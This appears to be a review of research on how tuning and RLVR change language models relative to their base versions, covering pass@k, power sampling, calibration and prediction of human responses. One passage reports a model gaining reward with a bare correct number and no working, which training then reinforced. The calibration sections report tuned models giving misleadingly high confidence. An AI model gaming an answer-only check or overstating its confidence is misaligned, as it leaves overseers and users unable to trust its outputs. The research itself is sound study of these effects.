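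Another task was to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is", because one dog remains. The tuned models were clearly better at this, and only they became reliable at choosing "is" with increasing size. The base models could do the subtraction, since they still wrote the right number when the researchers supplied the wrong verb. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference between the two tasks to training data, since the first resembles ordinary text and the second involves mathematics, which developers emphasise in tuning.

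Giving both models the same prompt can still put the tuned one at a disadvantage. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) used one plain prompt for puzzles about abstract patterns. Tuning improved the larger Qwen models and Llama 3.1 70B, but not Llama 3.2 3B, whose accuracy fell from 51.0% to 39.5%. When the researchers added the chat template for the tuned Llama 3.3 70B, its accuracy on multiple-choice puzzles made of symbols rose from 33.5% to 80.5%.

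Multiple choice lowered the base models' scores. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B solved 91.5% of the English puzzles when it could write the answer, but 62.5% when it had to choose a letter.

A model can also do worse with its own chat template. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) studied an internal signal that models use to find a fact by its position in a list. The researchers changed this signal and measured how often the model gave the fact that the new signal pointed to. The tuned Qwen2.5-3B gave that fact 72.2% of the time with a plain prompt and 48.0% with its own template. This was the only large gap among the Qwen models, and it came from the template rather than tuning.

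The number of tries still matters when the conditions are otherwise reasonable. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compared base and post-trained models from several families on three benchmarks. Among the smallest models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, post-training taught basic skills that the base models lacked, such as writing a valid tool call, and increased the number of tasks they could solve at all. Among the largest, the average base model overtook the post-trained one at about 22 tries and was clearly ahead at 128. But the base models almost never solved a task on every try, while the post-trained models were much more consistent.

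The 30-point leads for base models mostly disappear once the prompt, sampling and grading are reasonably fair. Tuning gives small models a real advantage on mathematics and tool use. Large base and chat models usually score within a few points of each other on knowledge tests and short skill tests, and either may be ahead. A large base model's clearest advantage is that it solves more problems when it has dozens of tries and something can pick out the correct one.

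## Whether reasoning training goes beyond what the base model can solve

RLVR greatly improves single-try scores in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about why. Training may only make the model more likely to write solutions that its base model already produced occasionally, which researchers call sharpening, or it may let the model solve problems that the base model couldn't solve at all. Pass@k helps distinguish these possibilities, because hundreds of tries at a problem usually show whether the base model can solve it.

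### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on school and competition mathematics. This training started directly from the base models, so SFT can't explain any difference. They gave both versions of each model the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled at least 128 answers to each problem, and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and some other competition problems.

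The RLVR versions did better on a single try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model led its RLVR version by about 9 points at 128 tries on Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems. Two RLVR models known for their AIME results, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but also lost their lead. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, including all 19 that its RLVR version solved.

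Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves. They measured it at several points on 821 olympiad-level problems that they had kept out of the training:

| Training steps | Solved in one try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled single-try accuracy and lowered accuracy at 256 tries by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised single-try accuracy by only 3 points and lowered accuracy at 256 tries by more than 4. Three of the six reinforcement learning algorithms tested ended very slightly above the base model at 256 tries. So after a short run the trained and base models are nearly tied at 256 tries, and the base model leads clearly with longer training or more tries.

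Some of the single-try gain probably comes from tidier output. Without worked examples, the base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical responses.

The curves also crossed in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures, but in those tests the training started from models that had already gone through some tuning. The paper lists which of about 50 programming problems each model solved. The starting model solved 23 and the RLVR version solved 20, one of which the starting model had missed.

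When Yue and colleagues raised the RLVR model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, it improved slightly at large k, but the base model still did better. This test addresses the objection that RLVR makes a model's answers more alike, so a higher temperature might restore its range.

Distillation had the opposite effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT on worked solutions by R1, a far larger model. It stayed well above its base model along the whole curve, while an RLVR version of the same base did not. Post-training on a stronger model's solutions can therefore expand the set of problems a model solves. It is harder to tell whether a model can do this by learning only from its own attempts.

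### When every attempt fails

GRPO draws a group of answers to each problem, often eight, and gives each answer an "advantage":

advantage = (reward of the answer − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight answers is right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the right answer gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong answer gets about −0.38.

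If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is zero and so is the average. The top of the fraction is then zero for every answer, so the problem has no effect on the weights. (Developers add a tiny constant to the bottom to avoid dividing by zero.) With GRPO, the model therefore learns nothing from a problem until at least one of its own answers is right. The problem also has no effect if all eight answers are right.

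If a base model solves a problem on 1% of its tries, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries, which is what pass@256 measures. But when training samples answers in groups of eight, 92% of the groups contain no right answer, so training rarely rewards the solution.

The workshop paper *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* attributes a model's loss of solutions to the limits of sampling, because in the ideal formula for penalised reward every right answer becomes more likely, however rare it was. While a rare solution goes unrewarded, training on other problems keeps changing the shared weights and makes the model's usual approach more likely. If the rare solution becomes much less likely before it appears in a sampled group, later training is very unlikely to reward it.

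On this account, the losses should fall mainly on problems that the base model solves occasionally. There is little room for losses on problems it never solves, and training regularly rewards right answers on problems it often solves. The paper's remedy is to run the base model eight times on each problem. If every try fails, training leaves out the reward for that problem and only keeps the model close to its base.

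The paper reports that this improves results on a single try and at 256 tries, but its figures need checking. It reports about 654 lost problems among those with rare solutions but only about 201 among all problems, which can't both be right if the two counts cover the same set. The scores for one of its training runs are also identical to those Yue and colleagues had already published. The mechanism is plausible without these figures, because simple arithmetic gives the chance that every answer in a group is wrong.

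### Sharpening without training

If RLVR mostly sharpens the base model, a better way of sampling from the base model should produce much of the same improvement. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with a method called power sampling. It draws whole answers with new probabilities:

new probability of an answer ∝ (base model's probability of the answer)^α

They found that α = 4 worked best. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Raised to the fourth power, these become 0.0256 for the first answer and 0.0016 for each of the others. The total is 0.0304, so the first answer's new probability is 0.0256 / 0.0304, or about 0.84.

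This differs from sampling at a temperature of 1/4, which raises the probability of each token, rather than of the whole answer, to the fourth power. For example, if the first answer begins with "Let" and the other three begin with "Suppose", the base model gives "Let" a probability of 0.4 and "Suppose" 0.6. A low temperature then makes "Suppose" much more likely.

| | Base model | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling, α = 4 |
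|---|---|---|---|
| The first answer | 40% | 16% | 84% |
| Each of the other three | 20% | 28% | 5% |

The low temperature lowers the probability of the most likely answer, because it favours an opening with many mediocre continuations over an opening with a single good continuation. This could matter in reasoning, where an early choice of method may lead to either one clean solution or many confused ones.

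Nobody can calculate the new probabilities directly, since that would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible answers. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method in statistics that only needs to compare two answers at a time. It works like this:

1. The base model writes 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. The software picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
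3. The software compares the probabilities of the old and new versions, each raised to the fourth power, and corrects for how likely the model was to propose each one. If the new version comes out ahead, the software keeps it. Otherwise it keeps the new version with a probability equal to the ratio between the two.
4. After ten attempts at rewriting, the model adds another 192 tokens and the process repeats.

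At no point does the software check whether the answer is right. Karan and Du compared the results with those of GRPO on competition mathematics. The scores are for a single final answer on MATH-500, on HumanEval (164 short programming problems) and on the science questions in GPQA:

| Base model and test | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
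| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |

Power sampling comes close to GRPO on the kind of mathematics used in the GRPO training, and beats it on programming. Lowering the temperature is enough to get much of power sampling's improvement over ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, it provides 19 of the 25 points. A study that compares an RLVR model with a base model sampled at a temperature of 1 will therefore overstate what the training did.

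Karan and Du's largest lead over GRPO, about 60 points on HumanEval, came from Phi-3.5-mini, which is a tuned model. GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so beating it means little. Wu and colleagues found signs that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised many MATH-500 problems, which could have inflated Karan and Du's results on that test because their method looks for high-probability text.

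Power sampling also avoids the usual loss at large k. On MATH-500, GRPO's curve flattened as the number of tries (k) grew, while power sampling stayed ahead of GRPO and ended level with the base model. This is to be expected from the formula, which makes rare answers rarer but can't remove them permanently, because the model's weights don't change.

With the settings above and an average answer of 679 tokens, the method generates about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. It needs this extra computation for every question, whereas GRPO's training is done once. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduced the computation by rewriting only near points where the model is uncertain about the next token. On HumanEval, 57% of the blocks contained no such point. This version ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original and reached 75.8% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

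These results support sharpening as the explanation for the effects of a short GRPO run on one mathematics dataset. They are weaker evidence about reasoning models that write many thousands of tokens, because Karan and Du limited answers to 3,072 tokens.

### Steering a base model with its reasoning version

Power sampling reproduces the scores of an RLVR model but doesn't show what training changed inside the model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to separate two things a reasoning model might have learned: how to carry out a reasoning step, such as checking a result or going back to an earlier point, and when to do so.

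They first sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's working into 5 to 15 types, using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes the model's internal activations in terms of a few recurring patterns. For each type, they then trained a vector, a fixed list of numbers to add to the base model's activations. They adjusted the vector to make the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's next token where the two models disagreed.

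To solve a problem, the researchers ran both models side by side. Where both would write the same next token, the software used it. Where they disagreed, the reasoning model's activations determined which type of step was due, the software added the matching vector to the base model's activations, and the base model wrote the token. The measure of success was the share of the gap between the two models that this closed:

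gap recovered = (steered base model's score − base model's score) / (reasoning model's score − base model's score)

Three of the nine pairs have the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them easy to compare. These are their results on MATH-500:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
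| R1-Distill-32B | SFT on R1's solutions | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

On three mathematics tests, steering recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for the four models trained only with reinforcement learning. It recovered much less for distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues report 11%, but their detailed results average about 8% for the four distilled models, and 11% only if QwQ-32B is counted as one of them.

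Their explanation is that reinforcement learning works on a model's own attempts, so it mostly reinforces kinds of steps the model can already carry out, and the reasoning model learns when to use them. Distillation trains a model to imitate a teacher whose steps may be unfamiliar, so the student has to learn or change the steps themselves. Steering recovered more from the larger distilled models than from the smaller ones, perhaps because a large base model already knows more of the teacher's techniques.

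Several checks suggest that the vectors trigger particular kinds of reasoning. For the models trained with reinforcement learning, the software steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. When it chose the type of step at random, recovery in two of the pairs fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. When random directions replaced the trained vectors, the steered model did worse than the plain base model.

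However, the steered system still depends on the reasoning model, which runs throughout and determines when to intervene, and the vectors come from training on its output. The experiment shows that a base model can carry out many of the steps when steered, but a user without the reasoning model still wouldn't know when to trigger them. Even for reinforcement learning, about half of the gap remained on competition mathematics in the larger models, and the experiment doesn't show whether the remainder consists of new skills or of timing that a few vectors can't capture. The low figure for distilled models could also reflect the limits of the vectors, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge.

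### Right answers from wrong working

In their mathematics tests, Yue and colleagues checked only the final number, so a lucky guess could count as correct. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. A base model that tries many different answers might gain more from lucky guesses than an RLVR model that mostly repeats the same answers.

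Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain the base model's results. They removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because the base model could sometimes guess the answer without any working, and the curves on the other 18 looked much the same. They also read the working behind right answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved on less than 5% of its tries. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6.

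So lucky guesses don't explain most of the base model's successes on the problems they checked. But the AIME check covers very few problems, and it asks only for one sound solution among many tries. The programming results are stronger evidence against the objection, since a wrong program will rarely pass a good set of tests. (They are weaker evidence about base models, because the training there started from tuned ones.)

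The objection persists in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which cites a 2025 paper by Wen, Liu and others finding that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning when the measure takes the working into account. If a base model's right answers rest on bad working more often than the trained model's do, counting only right answers with sound working would move the crossing point to a larger k or remove it.

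Incorrect reasoning also causes problems during training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes experiments in which a small Qwen model trained on one problem at a time. Training on easy and medium problems usually maintained or improved its accuracy on other problems. Hard problems had erratic effects, and some made the model worse.

In one harmful case, the model answered a geometry problem with just the number 40 and no working. The number was right, so the checker rewarded it, and training made answers without working more common. This is a serious difficulty for using RLVR to go beyond the base model, because the model could learn most from problems at the edge of its ability, but those are also the problems where a rare right answer is most likely to be an accident.

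### Problems that become solvable

A model's total pass@256 can fall even if training taught it to solve new problems. Suppose a base model can solve 80 of 100 problems within 256 tries. If the trained model can solve 6 of the other 20 but can no longer solve 10 of the original 80, the total falls to 76.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such hidden gains in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 competition problems and tracked test problems that the base model had failed on all 256 tries. Some of these became solvable, mostly early in training. As training continued, the model stopped solving a larger number of problems that the base model could solve.

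Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average single-try accuracy on two of the harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Yuan and colleagues call this overtraining. Once a model solves a problem in one of eight tries, its pass@256 is already close to 100%. Further training on that problem can hardly raise that figure, but it still concentrates the model's probability on the solutions it already produces most often.

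They tested the explanation by training copies of the model, each only on problems with a given number of successes in eight tries. The copy trained on problems with no successes ended with a higher pass@256 than the base model on the harder tests. Copies trained on problems with more successes tended to score lower than the base model.

GRPO would have learned nothing from the problems with no successes. Yuan and colleagues could use them because they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and didn't subtract the group's average. This makes the sampled wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for all other answers, including right ones that the model has yet to produce. So some versions of RLVR can learn from complete failure, although GRPO and similar methods can't.

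They then built this into a method that puts most of its weight on problems with few or no successes. The table compares its pass@256 with that of the base model and of REINFORCE, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that they ran on the same data:

| Test | Base model | REINFORCE | Weighted towards unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
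| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The method also improved single-try accuracy on all four tests, by 2.5 to 12.7 points. It prevented nearly all of the usual loss, which is good evidence that the loss isn't an unavoidable result of RLVR. The evidence that the method expands the model's abilities is weaker, because three of the four scores are within half a point of the base model's, and the 10-point gain on AIME amounts to three problems.

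Cai and colleagues found larger gains with help from a stronger model. They first drew 256 answers to each training problem to find which problems the model being trained could barely solve and which it couldn't. The stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 problems near that line, 10 on each side. The researchers trained the model on these solutions with a little SFT, then used GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the cycle three times.

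They applied this to five models and tested each on 560 problems. Before training, there were 538 cases in which a model failed all 256 tries at a problem. After training, the models solved 226 of these. The total number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the models must also have failed 38 that they had solved before. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

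Because training included the teacher's solutions, this doesn't show a model surpassing its base through reinforcement learning alone, although 20 solutions per cycle is very little teaching. At least three of the five starting models had also gone through post-training.

The starting scores also look too low, which is a bigger problem. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters scored 0% on AIME 2024 in a single try, which is hard to believe for a reasoning model. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.7% on MATH-500, about half of what Yue and colleagues got from the same model. If the prompt or a length limit lowered these scores, some of the newly solved problems may reflect better formatted or shorter answers rather than better mathematics.

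Chance also affects any count of newly solvable problems. A model that solves a problem once in 300 tries on average has a 43% chance of failing all 256 tries. Some problems would therefore move from unsolved to solved if the researchers ran the base model again.

Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and others, for the finding that longer training may also expand a model's abilities if developers control it carefully. Longer training can't be enough by itself, since models lost solutions in the longer run by Yue and colleagues and in the later passes of the overtraining study.

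RLVR doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 through 13 checkpoints of its RLVR training. Single-try accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of about 3 problems out of the 128 they tested this way. The earliest checkpoint came after 200 steps of RLVR, so the study doesn't compare the model with its base.

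Bangera and Gupta also planted arithmetic mistakes in worked solutions and trained classifiers to detect them from the model's activations. The classifiers did about equally well at every checkpoint, so the model's internal representation of these mistakes did not become clearer as its answers improved. This fits sharpening better than learning a new skill.

### Which claims are compatible

Sharpening, losing rare solutions and solving new problems can all happen in one training run, and Yuan and colleagues observed all three. Most of the early gain in a typical run seems to be sharpening, because better sampling from the base model can achieve much of the same gain. The loss of rare solutions is real, but it depends on how long training lasts and which problems it concentrates on. The evidence that trained models solve new problems is weaker, but it is enough to reject the claim that RLVR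 can never take a model beyond what its base model can solve in a few hundred tries.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about terminology. If training raises a solution's probability from one in a million to one in ten, one researcher can call it sharpening, because the base model could in principle have written the solution. Another can call it a new ability, because the base model had about a 0.03% chance of writing it in 256 tries. The second description is more helpful to users, who won't generate and check a million answers.

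Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods. They suggest that much larger training runs, or training in which a model acts over many turns and learns from the results, might produce new kinds of reasoning.

All of these studies used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, nearly always on mathematics or short programs. Many used Qwen2.5, whose base versions may have gained some of their reasoning ability from mid-training. The largest commercial reasoning models have had far more reinforcement learning and have no public base versions to test.

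## Whether tuning harms calibration and the prediction of text and people

Exam scores count right answers but don't measure how much probability the model gave them. In pretraining, a model learns to assign probabilities, and tuning might damage this ability even when exam scores hardly change.

### How researchers measure calibration

A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Researchers usually sort a model's answers into ten groups by probability. In each group they compare the average probability with the share of right answers, and then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

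expected calibration error (ECE) = Σ (answers in the group / all answers) × |share right − average probability|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, it gives its answer a probability of 0.9 and gets 45 right, an accuracy of 0.75, so the gap is 0.15. On the other 40, it gives its answer a probability of 0.6 and gets 22 right, an accuracy of 0.55, so the gap is 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the questions, so it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

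A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful probabilities. A model that gives 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its probabilities can't help anyone decide which answers to check. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) therefore look at the spread of the probabilities as well as the ECE.

### Multiple-choice questions before and after tuning

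The best-known comparison comes from the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. On part of MMLU, the expected calibration error was 0.007 for GPT-4 base and 0.074 for the version after RLHF. When OpenAI plotted accuracy against probability, the two matched almost exactly for the base model but not for the tuned model.

Newer open models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their tuned versions on MMLU. These are the results with a plain prompt for the base models and the chat template for the tuned ones:

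| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Every tuned model was more accurate and worse calibrated. The chat template explains little of this. Without it, the tuned models' ECE was already 0.131 higher than the base models' on average, and the template added another 0.027. Gemma 3 4B did about as badly as it could, since a model that gave 100% to every answer and was right 58% of the time would score 0.42. (The paper describes its ECE as covering all four options of each question. A fully confident model would then score only about 0.21, so the figures seem to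 cover just the top answer.)

Calibration varies more among reasoning models. Müller and colleagues had models reason first and then took the probability of the final answer letter. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral put nearly all the probability on one letter, as many chat models do. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning models weighed several options in their reasoning and were calibrated about as well as their base models or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but they couldn't test it because the developers haven't published enough detail. On short factual questions, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between chat and reasoning models.

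### Calibration over meanings

The probability of a single letter measures a model's confidence only when the question has lettered options. Without them, the model can write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so no single token's probability measures its confidence in the answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses give Paris as the answer, the confidence is 70%.

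More than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics questions covered models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with five worked examples in every prompt. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, nearly all of them were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Many tuned models were overconfident. Results from one set of models based on Mistral 7B suggest that DPO contributes to this. The model was still fairly well calibrated after SFT, but much less so after further training with DPO.

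Base models also lost their calibration when they wrote out their reasoning. On school mathematics they became underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly always right but appeared in far less than 100% of the samples. So a base model's probabilities are reliable for quick answers and less so for long reasoning.

### Why the objective matters

The pretraining loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match actual frequencies. Suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on a kind of question with two possible answers, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining will make such an easy improvement if the network can learn it.

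To be well calibrated, a base model has to predict, before it writes the first token, how its own answers will be distributed. This is easy when the question is what the capital of France is, but hard when a problem takes a page of working, which would explain why writing out the working spoils a base model's calibration. Researchers tested this by training small add-ons to predict each Qwen2.5 base model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Where the add-on succeeded, the model was usually well calibrated.

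A reward for correctness works differently. Suppose that, on the same questions, the model now correctly gives its main answer a probability of 0.6 but can't tell when that answer is wrong. The main answer gets an average reward of 0.6 and the alternative 0.4. Under the formula for the penalised reward, training multiplies the odds of the main answer by exp(0.2/β). If β is 0.1, the odds rise from 1.5 to about 11, and the probability from 0.6 to 0.92. A single sampled answer is then right 58% of the time instead of 52%, so the model does better on the test, but its probabilities become misleading. With no penalty, the best strategy is to always give the main answer.

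Human preferences can add to the problem. Research that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite found that reward models often score confident responses higher, whether or not the responses are right.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same prediction loss as pretraining, so it needn't cause overconfidence and can repair it. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that SFT reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. The paper proposes a round of SFT after reinforcement learning to restore calibration. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from particular rewards and could be avoided.

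### Asking for confidence, or correcting it

Defenders of chat models reply that users can ask a model how sure it is instead of relying on its raw token probabilities. Early research found that tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their probabilities, but more recent results are discouraging. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each of the four options in MMLU questions as a percentage. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned ones. Since three of the four options are always wrong, a model that gave 100% to every option would have an ECE of 0.75.

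The models were poorly calibrated partly because they gave an answer more confidence when it appeared as their own than when the same answer came from the user. Presenting the answer as the user's lowered the expected calibration error for stated percentages by 0.18 on average, but by only 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B. Müller and colleagues found that chat models mostly stated a few high confidence values that had no visible relation to accuracy.

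Another remedy is to correct the probabilities afterwards. In temperature scaling, a developer uses questions with known answers to find the temperature at which the model's probabilities best fit those answers. If a model gives 0.99 to one of two answers and is right 80% of the time, a temperature of about 3.3 lowers the 0.99 to 0.80. But if it gives 0.99 to nearly every answer it chooses, right or wrong, the corrected values will all be close to 0.80, which is accurate on average but useless for choosing which answers to check. According to Müller and colleagues, many tuned models have roughly this problem.

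Sampling several responses works better. Müller and colleagues generated ten responses to each prompt and used the share that agreed as the confidence. For both chat and reasoning models, higher agreement went with higher accuracy, even on hard science questions. This need not conflict with the overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found, because one of Müller's main measures was a correlation, and a model can be overconfident throughout and still be right more often when its answers agree more. The method takes ten times as much computing, and it fails when a model repeats the same mistake.

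Some researchers instead use the probabilities of the matching base model. This may not work for reasoning models, because the base model has to assign probabilities to long reasoning unlike anything it would write. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested this method on five Qwen3 models, and it did worse than agreement between samples on every model and dataset.

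### Predicting ordinary text

Tuning also makes models worse at predicting text, the task they were pretrained on. In November 2025, Yuan and colleagues measured how well open models predict a mixture of books, web pages, code and papers before and after post-training. The chat versions did worse, and the drop was larger for recent models with elaborate post-training, such as Qwen3. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to reinforcement learning, but they compared whole model families and didn't separate its effect from that of SFT.

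Tuning can be expected to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. The SFT loss covers only the assistant's responses, and the RLHF penalty for drift covers only responses to the training prompts. Unless the developers mix in pretraining text, nothing in either stage keeps the model's predictions for a novel or a news report from changing. A plain document also lacks the chat template, so it differs from the inputs the chat model was tuned on.

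Tuning can make a model much worse at predicting plain text. It raised the loss of ByteDance's Seed-OSS by 0.59 bits per token, which means that the chat version gives the actual next token about two-thirds of the probability that the base version gives it, on a geometric average. That is more than the 0.49-bit gap between the Qwen3 base models with 14 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, even though the smaller one is only about an eighth of the size. This suggests that loss on plain text is a poor measure of how much knowledge a model loses in tuning.

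The exam results rule that out, and Yuan and colleagues' own data suggest a milder explanation. They also tested base models at a temperature of 0.7, which makes predictions more extreme without changing any weights, and the loss of Qwen3 8B still rose from 2.87 to 3.17 bits. More extreme predictions can therefore account for a rise about half as large as Seed-OSS's without any loss of knowledge. The rest could come from the chat model's tendency to predict its own style or from real forgetting, and the loss alone can't distinguish between them. A changed default probably explains most of the rise.

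### Which sentence is more plausible

One way to look for lost knowledge is to compare the probabilities of two sentences that differ in a single respect. "The nanny tutored the boy" describes a more likely event than "The boy tutored the nanny", and a model that has learned this should give the first sentence a higher probability. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested the base and tuned versions of three models with 7 billion parameters on such pairs. The table gives the share of pairs that each model ranked correctly:

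| Type of pair | Mistral, base / tuned | Falcon, base / tuned | MPT, base / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people swap roles | 82% / 73% | 79% / 74% | 71% / 71% |
| A person and an object swap roles | 95% / 93% | 97% / 94% | 93% / 93% |
| An actor wins an award or a battle | 91% / 93% | 92% / 91% | 93% / 93% |

In most cases tuning made little difference. The base version was significantly better in two of the nine comparisons and the tuned version in one. The only large drop was Mistral's, from 82% to 73%. When the researchers instead asked directly which of the two sentences was more plausible, the tuned Mistral was right 84% of the time and its base version 63%. So the tuned model still had the knowledge, but asking it a question now revealed that knowledge better than its probabilities did.

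But questions weren't reliable in general. The tuned Mistral did much worse with other wordings, and Falcon and MPT were at chance with every prompt.

### Predicting people in experiments

Base models have a clearer advantage at predicting what people do. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled Psych-201, a set of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. In one experiment, people pressed one key if a string of letters was an English word and another if it wasn't. One participant correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but also rejected "seaplane", the kind of mistake a good model of people has to allow for.

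The researchers measured the probability each model gave to participants' actual responses. Base models did better in almost every comparison across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. Their average advantage was 0.11 standard deviations over chat models and 0.14 over reasoning models. These effects are small (researchers conventionally call 0.2 small) but consistent. The gap has also grown, from 0.02 for Qwen2 chat models to 0.16 for Qwen3.5 chat models, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

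Overconfidence alone can't explain the gap. If tuning only made the probabilities more extreme, each model's most likely response would stay the same and match people's choices just as often, but after tuning it matched them less often. The gap was widest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that people reason with shortcuts that a base model learns from their writing, and that training towards correct answers overwrites those shortcuts.

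Base models also predict people's reading times better than their tuned versions do, as Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin found in 2024. Researchers can compare a model's probabilities with reading times because people slow down at words that are hard to predict. Models that predict text better don't always predict reading times better. For example, Oh and Schuler reported in 2023 that larger models fit reading times worse than smaller ones.

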